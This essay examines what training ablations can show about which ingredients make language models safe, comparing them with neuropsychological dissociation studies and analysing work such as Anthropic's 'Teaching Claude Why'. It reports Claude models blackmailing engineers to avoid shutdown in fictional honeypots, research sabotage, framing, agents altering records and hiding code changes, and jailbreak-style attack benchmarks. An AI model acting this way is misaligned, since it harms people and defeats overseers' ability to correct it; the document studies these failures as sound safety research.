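# What ablation experiments can and cannot show about which training ingredient makes models safe

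## How models are trained, and how psychologists reason from brain damage

An ablation experiment removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Safety researchers who work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often leave out one part of a model's training. If the resulting model behaves less safely, they credit the missing part with the original model's safety. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, have argued for decades over a very similar inference. When a patient loses one ability after an injury but keeps another, neuropsychologists ask what that reveals about how a healthy mind is organised. Applying their arguments to language models requires knowing how developers train a model and test its safety, and what neuropsychologists conclude from their patients.

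### The stages of training

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, by far the longest stage of training, developers adjust the parameters to make the network better at predicting an enormous collection of ordinary text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for every stage of training a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so their recipe is a convenient example. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

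Most of the experiments that matter here also have a midtraining stage. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it very broadly, as any phase between two other stages. In a survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report that developers typically change the quality of the data, the schedule of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and the length of text that the model can handle at once. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the cooldown at the end of pretraining, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses it for roughly the final tenth of the training before post-training. Both uses fit a narrower definition, in which midtraining is the last phase of pretraining and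 has a different data mix and learning rate. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of the pretraining budget.

Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 models that reason step by step before answering was trained on about 2.27 million examples, about 90,000 of them from three safety data sets. In preference training, the model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answers from a large model and the worse ones from a much smaller model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. For example, a mathematics answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference solution and 0 otherwise.

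An ingredient is any part of this process that a researcher can remove: a data set, a whole stage, a reward, or a step in preparing data. Even a small preparation step can greatly change a score. When Ettinger and colleagues left the special markers that open and close a chat turn in one midtraining data set, the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, it scored 46.02. The model had begun to print the markers in its answers, and most of the drop occurred because the scoring program could not parse them, so the zero did not show that the model could no longer do arithmetic.

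Training ingredients can also affect safety without being labeled as safety training. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 used prompts from mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. When the team extended that stage from 750 to 2,300 steps for the larger model, the model's score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6 (higher is better). The comparison doesn't show which of the four kinds of prompt was responsible.

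### What "safe" means in these experiments

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that succeed; lower is safer. Minder and colleagues averaged it over eight benchmarks. Some make a harmful request directly, others use role-play or persuasion, and one has a second language model keep rewriting the request to get past a refusal. On the seven benchmarks without rewriting, they sampled five answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of the five was harmful. Under this rule, a model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten has an attack success rate of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if the samples are independent. Because the scoring rule affects the result so much, rates from two laboratories are comparable only if both used the same rule.

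Another kind of test gives the model a written dilemma and records which option it picks. Tice and colleagues built 4,174 such questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model has to design its own successor. The aligned action is to make a successor that follows the official specification, and the misaligned action is to make one that is loyal to the model's own values but appears to evaluators to follow the specification. The researchers averaged results over eight phrasings of the prompt, with the options in both orders, because order can affect a model's choice. A model that chose at random would score 50%. Minder and colleagues used another set of dilemmas and measured preference by the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, since some models avoid choosing when asked outright. These tests are easy to run and cover situations that would be hard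 to stage, but they don't establish whether a model would act on the same preference when it has real tools and a long task.

The third measure, over-refusal, is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. It is a check on the attack success rate, because a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

A model can improve on one of these measures without improving on another. Minder and colleagues added first-person comments on ethical values to the training text. When they added them only in midtraining, the attack success rate fell, but the model chose no better in the dilemmas than models trained without the comments. Anyone who claims that an ingredient "makes models safe" therefore needs to name the test they used.

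### Removing an ingredient and removing a component

In a training ablation, researchers train a model again without one ingredient and compare it with the model trained on the full recipe. Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether writing about AI, much of it gloomy, teaches models to misbehave. They compared two models of 6.9 billion parameters, one of which was trained without documents that discussed AI or featured sinister machines such as HAL 9000. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The researchers repeated documents that had passed the filter so that both models trained on the same amount of text. Before any post-training, the unfiltered model picked the misaligned option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set of questions, the figures were 40% and 22%. Removing the documents made the model safer, so if the inference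 is sound, they had been doing harm. Each such run takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Component ablation disables part of a finished network, such as a neuron or a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads a text), without retraining. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports a case in which researchers removed a single direction from the activations throughout Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model that had refused 84.3% of harmful requests and 1.8% of harmless ones. They then needed only 120 queries to certify that the altered model refused fewer than 10% of harmful requests.

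They counted an answer as a refusal if it had a stock phrase such as "I cannot" near the start. A result in *Perturbation Probing* (2026) gives some reason for caution about that criterion. In a different model, researchers disabled 50 neurons that seemed to control refusal. The stock phrases disappeared, but the model still warned about the harm and did not comply. A scorer that checked only for those phrases would have recorded a loss of safety, although little more than the model's wording had changed.

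A component ablation removes part of a trained network and leaves the rest unchanged. A training ablation produces a different network, in which every parameter could end up with a different value. Although component ablation looks more like surgery, only training ablation directly tests what an ingredient contributed.

### Two patients

In September 1953 the American surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, to a distance of 8 cm from their tips, from a young man with epilepsy that no drug controlled. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that the man, known as HM, had an IQ of 112 after the operation, slightly above his earlier score. But he could not find his way to the house his family had moved into ten months earlier, and he reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. Half an hour after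 lunch he could not remember having eaten. In a standard test of learning pairs of words, he scored zero on the hard pairs and did not improve with practice. He could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards immediately after hearing them, so his short-term memory was intact.

HM's case is a single dissociation, in which an injury worsens one performance and spares another. It does not by itself show that separate parts of the mind handle short-term and long-term memory. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained in 1955 why this kind of evidence is not enough, and the philosopher Martin Davies sets out the argument in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Injuries to the temporal lobes impair the ability to tell things apart by sight. Suppose they leave touch unharmed. The temporal lobes may be specifically visual, or they may serve both senses, with sight more vulnerable to damage.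 Teuber called the second possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

Karl Lashley's earlier experiments on rats show how easily this could happen. Damage to more than 15% of the cortex, wherever it was, seriously disturbed a rat's memory of a complex maze, while a simpler maze habit survived the loss of as much as 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore disrupt the first and spare the second, even though the two tasks differ mainly in difficulty. Neuropsychologists now call this kind of dissociation a resource artifact.

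Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. He defined a double dissociation as a case in which one patient performs normally on task I and poorly on task II, while another patient, whose injury is elsewhere in the brain, shows the reverse. It is hard to explain both patients by supposing that one task is more vulnerable to brain damage. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who are more interested in the components of the mind than in places in the brain, later dropped the requirement that the injuries be in different places, and some have proposed stricter requirements for the scores.

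*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes KF, a London patient whose memory impairment was the reverse of HM's. KF was 28 and had injured the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He could reliably repeat only one spoken digit and often failed with two. Yet on a word-pair test from the same memory scale that HM had failed, he scored 14.5 against a normal average of 15.72. He learned a list of ten words in seven trials, while healthy people took nine on average, and he still recalled seven of the words two months later. Warrington and Shallice also checked whether trouble hearing or saying the digits could explain his poor repetition. KF could tap whenever he heard a given digit in a rapid series, so he perceived the digits. He did no better when he pointed to the digits on a card than when he said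 them, so speech was not the obstacle.

In the leading model of memory in the 1960s, new information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. HM fitted this model well enough, since his operation could have destroyed whatever long-term memory needs in addition to short-term memory. KF did not fit it, because the model implies that a man who can hold only one digit in short-term memory should learn next to nothing. Davies notes that Shallice later recalled telling Warrington, when he first heard of the case from her, that it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store that holds spoken words for a few seconds.

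Only KF's case was a problem for the single-route model. But without HM's case, a sceptic could reply that repeating digits is simply more fragile than learning words. That reply is hard to defend because HM could still repeat digits but had lost the ability to learn words.

Inferring separate components from a double dissociation is still an inference to the best available explanation. Davies stresses that no rule of logic leads from one to the other; the pattern shifts the balance of support between theories, as evidence does in any science. Psychologists can dispute such an inference for a long time. Some still hold that immediate repetition relies on activated long-term memory rather than a separate store, and that patients like KF have subtle problems with single words that earlier studies missed. To answer this objection, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) tested ten people in *A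 double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*. Nine had poor memory spans but perceived, understood and produced words normally. The tenth had severe difficulties with single words but did better than the other nine on short-term memory. Critics responded with a model that might account for the nine. *Both dissociations need to be considered* replied that the model had simulated only one half of the double dissociation.

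### The assumptions, and the parallel with training

Inferences from patients to the healthy mind rest on three assumptions, which Davies states. The first, modularity, is that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. The second, subtractivity, is that brain damage can remove or impair components and the connections between them but cannot add new ones. The third, universality, is that all healthy people share the same arrangement of components. HM and KF count as evidence about one system only if the two men had the same kind of memory before their injuries, and if the injuries only removed or impaired parts of it. Critics have challenged both conditions for brains, and both are harder to defend for a retrained network.

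In language model experiments, the retrained model corresponds to the patient, the removed ingredient to the lesion, and a safety test to the memory task. The model trained on the full recipe is the healthy comparison. If leaving out a data set raises the attack success rate but doesn't change the model's choices in dilemmas, that is a single dissociation. A double dissociation also requires a second ingredient whose removal changes those choices but doesn't raise the attack success rate.

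In some ways the researcher who trains models is better placed than Scoville or Warrington. She decides what to remove and, with enough computing power, can repeat the removal as often as she likes. But HM had a normal memory until his operation, which removed part of a brain that had developed with that part in place. The retrained model never had the missing ingredient, so it learned everything without it.

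## What removing one ingredient measures

The result of a training ablation is a leave-one-out effect, the difference between the scores that the recipes with and without the ingredient produce on average:

leave-one-out effect = E[score without the ingredient] − E[score with the full recipe]

E is the expected value, the average over many training runs of the same recipe with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). Apart from the removed ingredient, the recipe stays the same. When the score is a rate of harmful behaviour, a positive effect means the model is less safe without the ingredient.

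In a toy experiment from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics questions whose worked solutions put the final answer in a box. When they then asked it for gift advice, facts and technical instructions, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers, apparently because it had learned the box as a convention of mathematics. When every training solution began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. Removing that sentence therefore has a leave-one-out effect of 10.3 − 94.5 = −84.2 percentage points, averaged over three seeds. The box stands in for behaviour that developers want everywhere but can demonstrate only in some situations.

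Luck is unlikely to produce a gap of 84 points, but a researcher who has trained each recipe only once can't rule it out for a gap of three or four. The test has to stay fixed as well as the recipe. In a later experiment on misbehaviour, de la Fuente and Conmy saw a gap of 8.3 points between two models shrink to 0.2 when they tested both in the same session. They also replaced a grading model that counted about twice as many cases as it should have, because the overcount varied between the tested models.

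### Four different claims

The boxing result directly supports one claim, that the sentence made a difference in this recipe. Researchers often draw stronger conclusions from such results. One is that the ingredient is necessary, meaning that no recipe reaches the desired result without it. Another is that it is sufficient, meaning that adding it produces the result across some stated range of recipes. A third is that the original model misbehaved because its training lacked the ingredient.

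An ingredient can make a large difference without being necessary. When De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the sentence about boxes with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to non-mathematical questions, a result they have no explanation for. The original sentence therefore isn't necessary to make the model box most of these answers, but none of the other replacements they tried reached 90%. A claim that an ingredient is necessary has to specify a threshold, and no single ablation can establish it, because an untested replacement might also meet that threshold.

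An ingredient can affect a model's safety even if its leave-one-out effect is zero. If two data sets each teach a model to refuse harmful requests, removing either one may change nothing, but a model trained on neither would comply.

Necessary ingredients are often insufficient. A language model needs pretraining to understand a written dilemma, but the model that Tice and colleagues pretrained on unfiltered text still chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. De la Fuente and Conmy found a less obvious case in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which misbehaved about 40–46% of the time in simulated scenarios that offered a chance to commit murder or copy material out without permission. After they trained it on about 10,000 answers that applied a philosophy of impermanence, the rate fell to 2–3%. But the rate went back up to 41% when a model trained this way was trained further on harmless general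 instructions, so the philosophical answers were no longer sufficient once that training followed them.

Adding an ingredient can also fix a fault that its absence did not cause. The neutral sentence raised boxing from 10.3% to 62.5%, but never having read that its question came from a larger set is an implausible explanation for the first model's failure to box gift advice. Tice and colleagues measured a suspected cause and a cure with the same test. Filtering out writing about AI had lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points. When they left that writing in and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text, the rate fell by 36 points, from 45% to 9%. On questions for which they had written no synthetic documents, filtering lowered the rate by 18 points and the added documents lowered it by 34. The effect of the added documents alone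 would not have shown how much of the problem came from existing writing about AI, or whether any of it did.

### What takes the ingredient's place

Removing data from a recipe leaves a gap, and the size of the effect depends on what the researcher puts there.

The simplest ablation removes an ingredient and puts nothing in its place. *HyperSafe* (2026), which describes a method for restoring safety to fine-tuned models, includes an ablation of this kind on LLaMA-3. The rate of harmful answers was 0.05% with all 18 training domains and 4.88% without the instruction-following domains. Removing the dialogue group, the mathematics and code group, or the question-answering group left the rate at 0.15% or less, and the researchers call those categories "dispensable for safety". But the instruction-following group had six domains and the others had only two or three each, so the comparison can't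 separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of its quantity. A run that removed six domains drawn at random from the other groups would help. Each run also removed only one group, so the model may still need some of the "dispensable" data.

Tice and colleagues kept the filtered model's dataset at full size by repeating documents, so only 453.5 billion of its 500 billion pretraining tokens were unique. Their 14-point difference therefore compares training on writing about AI with training on other web pages a second time. The repetition probably matters little, because there is no obvious reason why it would improve a model's choices in dilemmas. Removing whole documents is also crude, since a page that mentions AI usually contains much else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, when filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining text,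 removing individual tokens gave a better trade-off between unwanted and wanted capabilities than removing documents.

The removed ingredient can also be replaced with filler. The sentence about boxes had an effect of 84 points compared with no sentence, 73 compared with the least effective neutral sentence, and 32 compared with the most effective one. All three are correct leave-one-out effects. The comparison with no sentence includes whatever effect any opening sentence has on the model, and the comparisons with filler remove some of that effect.

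Researchers can also keep the data and mask the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, on certain tokens. The model still reads those tokens, but training no longer pushes it to produce them. Minder and colleagues also use masking in their work on ethical comments. De la Fuente and Conmy masked the boxed answers but kept the sentence about boxes. The model boxed 97.4% of its answers to non-mathematical questions, about as many as before, so it didn't need to be trained directly on writing the box. Deleting the boxes from the text would instead have tested whether the model needed to see them at all.

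In one experiment, replacing data and dropping it led to opposite conclusions. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash model on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 data. The model would commit blackmail in a simulated scenario when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers came from the Olmo data. For 540 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers involved role-play. Replacing the Gemini answers with the Olmo answers on only those prompts eliminated the blackmail, while dropping the prompts changed almost nothing.

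A researcher who had only dropped the prompts would have concluded that the role-play answers did not contribute to the blackmail. The team suggests that when examples of a behaviour are removed, the model picks up related behaviour from elsewhere in the data. Swapping in Olmo's answers gives the model something else to learn from those prompts, but it therefore measures the combined effect of removing Gemini's role-play and adding Olmo's way of answering.

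### *Teaching Claude Why*

Anthropic found that its Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of the work that followed. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), mainly uses the average rate of misbehavior across three honeypots, which are tests that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The honeypots test for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

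The researchers began by training on data that resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Training on these transcripts, which totaled 30 million tokens, lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%.

Next, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote its answers, and deleted the instructions before training. The most effective set told it to acknowledge its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant resisted temptation in both data sets, but with the instructions it reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. The results were similar when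 the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each data set, so quantity alone does not explain the difference between 15% and 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Their comparison supports a slightly weaker claim, because the extra instructions could also have changed the length, tone or caution of the answers. Toy experiments by De la Fuente and Conmy partly address this problem. They trained some models on advice that took animal suffering seriously, and others on a control version that kept the practical recommendations but replaced the ethical reasons with ordinary practical ones. The models trained on the control version showed less concern for animals on new questions. Since the control answers still contained reasoning, the content of the reasons must have mattered. A parallel experiment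 on self-preservation had a weaker control, because its answers still argued that the model should stay in operation.

Anthropic was most interested in a data set that did not resemble the test. In this "difficult advice" set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. One user, for example, designs cybersecurity for a power grid and wonders whether automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The set has only 3 million tokens, but training on it worked as well on the honeypots as training on data that imitated them, and better on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment.

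The researchers built the data set in six steps. They divided Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) into sections, generated scenarios, and had Claude draft the user's prompt. Claude then rewrote the prompt, answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution, and rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view. To find out which steps mattered, the researchers trained models on versions of the data set that each left out one of the rewrites.

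| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None added (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, answers that resist | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, answers written under the best extra instructions | about 3% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the prompt rewrite | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without the response rewrite | 19% |

### Nineteenfold or eighteen points

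Kutasov and colleagues credit the response rewrite with a 19-fold reduction in misalignment. The rate was 19% without the rewrite, which implies about 1% for the full data set, a difference of 18 percentage points. The odds of misbehaviour (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) are 0.19/0.81, or 0.235, without the rewrite and 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, with it, so the odds ratio is about 23. For the prompt rewrite, the ratio of the rates is 2, the difference is 1 percentage point and the odds ratio is 2.02. The researchers say this doubling is within their error bars.

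The ratio is very sensitive to small changes in its denominator because the denominator is so small. If the full data set's true rate were 0.5%, the reduction would be 38-fold, and if it were 2%, the reduction would be 9.5-fold. The difference would fall only from 18.5 to 17 percentage points. In their introduction, Kutasov and colleagues say that the difficult advice data reduced misalignment to zero, in which case the ratio would be undefined.

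The choice of scale matters even more when predicting what the rewrite would do for another model. Suppose a model would misbehave 65% of the time without the rewrite. Assuming a constant ratio, the predicted rate with the rewrite is 3.4%; assuming a constant odds ratio, it is 7.4%; and assuming a constant difference, it is 47%. One ablation on one model gives no reason to prefer any of these assumptions, so it is safest to report the rates with and without the rewrite, from which readers can compute all three measures.

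On any scale, the response rewrite made a large difference to this data set. But the researchers removed the whole step and put nothing in its place. That step gave Claude a second attempt at the answer, showed it the relevant part of the constitution, and may have changed the answer's length or style. A useful extra control would have Claude rewrite the answers for clarity without seeing the constitution. If that version also reached about 1%, revision in general would explain the improvement.

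The rewrite is probably not necessary. The honeypot data reached about 3%, and about 1% at the larger size, with extra instructions and no final rewrite. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could answer and rewrite in one step. But the version without the rewrite got only to 19%, even with an instruction to follow the constitution. Although the instructions differed, the contrast suggests that a technique that works on one set of prompts may not work on another.

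To show that the response rewrite is sufficient, researchers would have to add it when other ingredients are missing. One run could skip the prompt rewrite and the instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrite the plain answers. If its rate were also near 1%, the response rewrite would be sufficient given these scenarios. Further runs could rewrite the honeypot answers and answers to everyday requests with no ethical dilemma. Repeating these runs with several seeds and another base model would show how far the result extends. The published runs can't show whether the response rewrite is sufficient. The data set lowered the rate by 3 points without it and by 21 with it, but dividing those 21 points among the steps also requires add-one-in effects, which are the changes from adding a single ingredient to a baseline that has none.

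Any claim that a training ingredient is sufficient also needs a named test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Anthropic has since described other failures in simulated deployments, including an agent altering records and an agent hiding a code change.

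### From the cure to the cause

Kutasov and colleagues also wanted to know why Claude 4 had misbehaved in the first place. Perhaps its safety training had rewarded such behaviour by accident. Perhaps training for other purposes, such as improving its capabilities, had generalised badly. Or perhaps the safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves. They now believe that the gaps were largely responsible. Their argument, set out as premises, runs roughly like this:

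- Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, without examples in which the model uses tools to act.
- Where safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model reverts to expectations from pretraining, which includes many stories about treacherous AI.
- Better safety data reduces the misbehaviour, and so do documents that change those expectations.
- These improvements survive reinforcement learning, and a model without them also improves during it, so the rest of training was not the source.
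- Gaps in safety training were therefore largely responsible.

The premise that better data fixed the behaviour is only weak evidence that gaps in the training data caused it, because better data could also have suppressed a habit that came from badly designed rewards or from capability training.

Adding an ingredient to training can reduce misalignment even if its absence did not cause the misalignment. In an appendix, Kutasov and colleagues report that misalignment fell by more when they placed an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals before well-behaved answers in the model's training data than when they left it out. Yet a lack of instructions to be ruthless was not why Claude 4 blackmailed people. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after identical post-training, a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than one that was not.

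The difficult advice set, the most efficient fix, is also an odd fit for the proposed gap. The gap was supposedly a lack of examples of acting with tools, but this set consists of conversations. The honeypot transcripts came much closer to the missing situations, yet the first version of them lowered the rate by only 7 points. The real gap may have been in ethical reasoning, but if "the gap" means whatever the successful data supplied, almost no result could disprove the hypothesis. Another of Anthropic's experiments fits the original version better. The researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the conversations used in reinforcement learning, although the tools were useless for the tasks. The model then improved faster on the honeypots, by a small but significant amount.

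The rest of the evidence deserves more weight than the cure. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If safety training had taught the Claude character to misbehave, the model should have misbehaved more under the name Claude. The result is consistent with the model behaving better when it recognises the character it was trained to be and falling back on older habits otherwise. Even under its own name, though, the model misbehaved at quite a high rate.

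The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AI, then gave it ordinary chat training. None of the stories targeted blackmail or situations like the honeypots. The model misbehaved less than one that wasn't trained on the stories, so expectations learned from pretraining-style text can affect behaviour even after some later training. This makes the proposed mechanism plausible but doesn't establish that it operated in Claude 4.

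The reinforcement learning runs are the most direct test of the rival explanations. Kutasov and colleagues started from four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution. The better-behaved versions kept their lead, and the baseline version improved too. In Anthropic's short account, a scaled-down version of post-training lowered misalignment only slightly before progress stopped. If the safety rewards had been encouraging blackmail, the rate should have risen. But these runs used environments that target harmlessness, or focused on alignment data, so they provide little evidence about whether training for coding and other capabilities had generalised badly. That possibility is not among the main hypotheses listed in the short account.

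*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* disputes a still narrower claim, the company's statement that the blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". (Hyperstition here means that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about.) In the comments, the author offers two other explanations that fit the same data. The model might have drawn on stories about people and cast itself as a disgruntled employee with a secret to exploit, or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power. A large dose of positive stories could have overwhelmed either tendency. A commenter replied that the stories still count as evidence because they show that pretraining can influence behaviour after later training, and that the best cure need not match the cause. The story experiment raises the probability that pretraining contributed,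 but it can't single out fiction about AI as the part of pretraining responsible. Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment tests that directly by removing the suspected cause, and it supports a partial contribution in a much smaller model on multiple-choice questions.

In Gemini, the same behaviour seems to have had a different source. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the production models on a range of safety tests, so reinforcement learning had apparently changed little. The team warns against extending this to other model families. In the blackmail experiment, the Gemini and Olmo versions of the training data used the same 10,000 prompts, so they covered the same situations and had the same gaps, yet only the Gemini version produced blackmail. Google DeepMind attributes the difference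 to a tendency to role-play that the Gemini answers passed on. The comparison is complicated by the fact that models trained on the Olmo answers were slightly less likely to notice the opportunity for blackmail, but they were also the least likely to take it when they did notice.

For Claude, gaps in safety training are the best supported of the three explanations, mainly because of the experiment with names and the reinforcement learning runs, but the evidence is not strong enough to call them "largely responsible". A direct test would measure misbehaviour after each stage of the original recipe (pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), then retrain the model without the capability environments. Kutasov and colleagues describe this kind of comparison as a simple way to check whether a particular environment causes a problem. If the misbehaviour persisted at the same rate, capability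 training was not needed to produce it. If it disappeared, something in the capability training had caused it, even though adding good advice had fixed it.

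## When one score falls and another does not: resource artifacts

Researchers who run an ablation often report a capability score beside the safety score, to check that the removal didn't simply make the model worse at everything. If the capability score barely changes, it is tempting to conclude that the ingredient contributes to safety in particular. The argument runs like this:

- Removing the ingredient made the model less safe.
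- Removing it left the model's capability score unchanged.
- If the ingredient had supplied something that both scores depend on, the capability score would have fallen too.
- The ingredient therefore serves safety specifically.

Resource artifacts show that the premise about a shared dependence is false. Davies takes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. This shows only that rare words are harder, not that the brain has a separate system for them.

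### One resource, two curves

A performance/resource curve shows how the score on a task changes with the amount of a resource. Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow introduced such curves in 1975 to study how people share limited mental effort between tasks, and Shallice applied them to brain damage in 1988. In Davies's account, something counts as a resource only if damage to the system reduces it and performance never improves as it shrinks. Two tasks that depend on the same resource can have curves of different shapes.

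Suppose two tests of a language model depend on a single resource, R, and on nothing else. The full training recipe supplies 100 units. The scores, in per cent, are:

knowledge accuracy = 80(1 − e^(−R/15))

attack success rate = 100 / (1 + e^((R − 70)/10))

Knowledge accuracy rises quickly and then levels off. The attack success rate stays high until the model has about 50 units and then drops steeply.

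| Units of the resource | Knowledge accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.9% | 4.7% |
| 80 | 79.6% | 26.9% |
| 50 | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| 20 | 58.9% | 99.3% |

Removing an ingredient that supplies 20 units of the resource raises the attack success rate by 22 points and lowers knowledge accuracy by 0.3 points, too little for an ordinary test to detect. Removing any other ingredient worth 20 units would have had the same effect, even though this result makes the one removed look like a safety ingredient. The result also depends on how much of the resource the recipe has to spare. If the recipe started with 140 units, losing 20 would raise the attack success rate only from 0.1% to 0.7%, and the same ingredient would seem to do nothing.

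Lashley's work on rats suggests separating the effect of an injury's place from the effect of its size. Rats lost a habit that depended on telling light from dark only when the injury hit one region, the area striata. Destroying that region also abolished their maze habit, but so did destroying any other region of equal size, so that loss depended on the size of the injury. Teuber suggested that any large enough injury might have both a specific effect that depends on its place and a general one that depends on its size. Likewise, a researcher who deletes a data set changes both what the training data contains and how much of it there is.

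### What the resource could be in training

The simplest resource artifacts come from differences in tokens and compute. Deleting a data set without replacing it shortens training, and behaviour that a model learns late or only weakly may suffer first. Tice and colleagues avoided this by repeating documents. But matching one resource can make another unequal. In preliminary experiments on ethical comments, Minder and colleagues matched the number of tokens, but the version with comments only in midtraining needed 10% more training steps because they had to show it the commented documents again.

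Data quality is harder to match. Much web text is poor, so a model may benefit from clean, well-reasoned additions on any subject. Minder and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and planned a control in which neutral summaries would replace the ethical comments. If the summaries lowered the attack success rate as much as the comments did, the moral content would not be needed to explain the improvement.

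General competence could affect safety scores because some safety tests also test understanding. To refuse a harmful request inside a story or a long persuasive argument, a model first has to recognise it. An ingredient that improves reading comprehension might therefore help a model refuse disguised requests without changing its answers to easy factual questions.

The last candidate is the total amount of safety training, which matters when researchers compare one safety score with another. Suppose that removing a data set makes a model more vulnerable to role-play but not to direct requests. The data set may have taught the model about role-play in particular. Or perhaps every safety example strengthens refusal a little, and resisting role-play attacks requires stronger refusal. In the second case, removing an equal number of other safety examples would do the same damage. The HyperSafe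 ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the group of data that seemed to matter most was also the largest.

### How far safety scores track capability

If safety scores generally rose and fell with capability, a change in general competence would be a likely explanation for any score change in an ablation. The evidence for this link differs greatly from test to test.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. It excluded eight benchmarks, four because the best models barely differed from the middling ones and four because the results depended too much on output format. On tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the rankings correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. *Safetywashing* (2024) had found a similar overlap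 between safety and capability benchmarks.

In one of their examples, from the widely used bias test BBQ, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must then say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Removing an ingredient that helps a model reason could therefore make the model look more biased.

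By contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a change in refusal may reflect a change in general caution. That wouldn't show up in a capability score but could in an over-refusal score.

The choice of score matters even within one benchmark for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on several agent-safety benchmarks. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each as safe or unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on the safe records and its accuracy on the unsafe records had a rank correlation of +0.71 with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only +0.16. In fictional scenarios that offered an opportunity to blackmail someone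 or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40.

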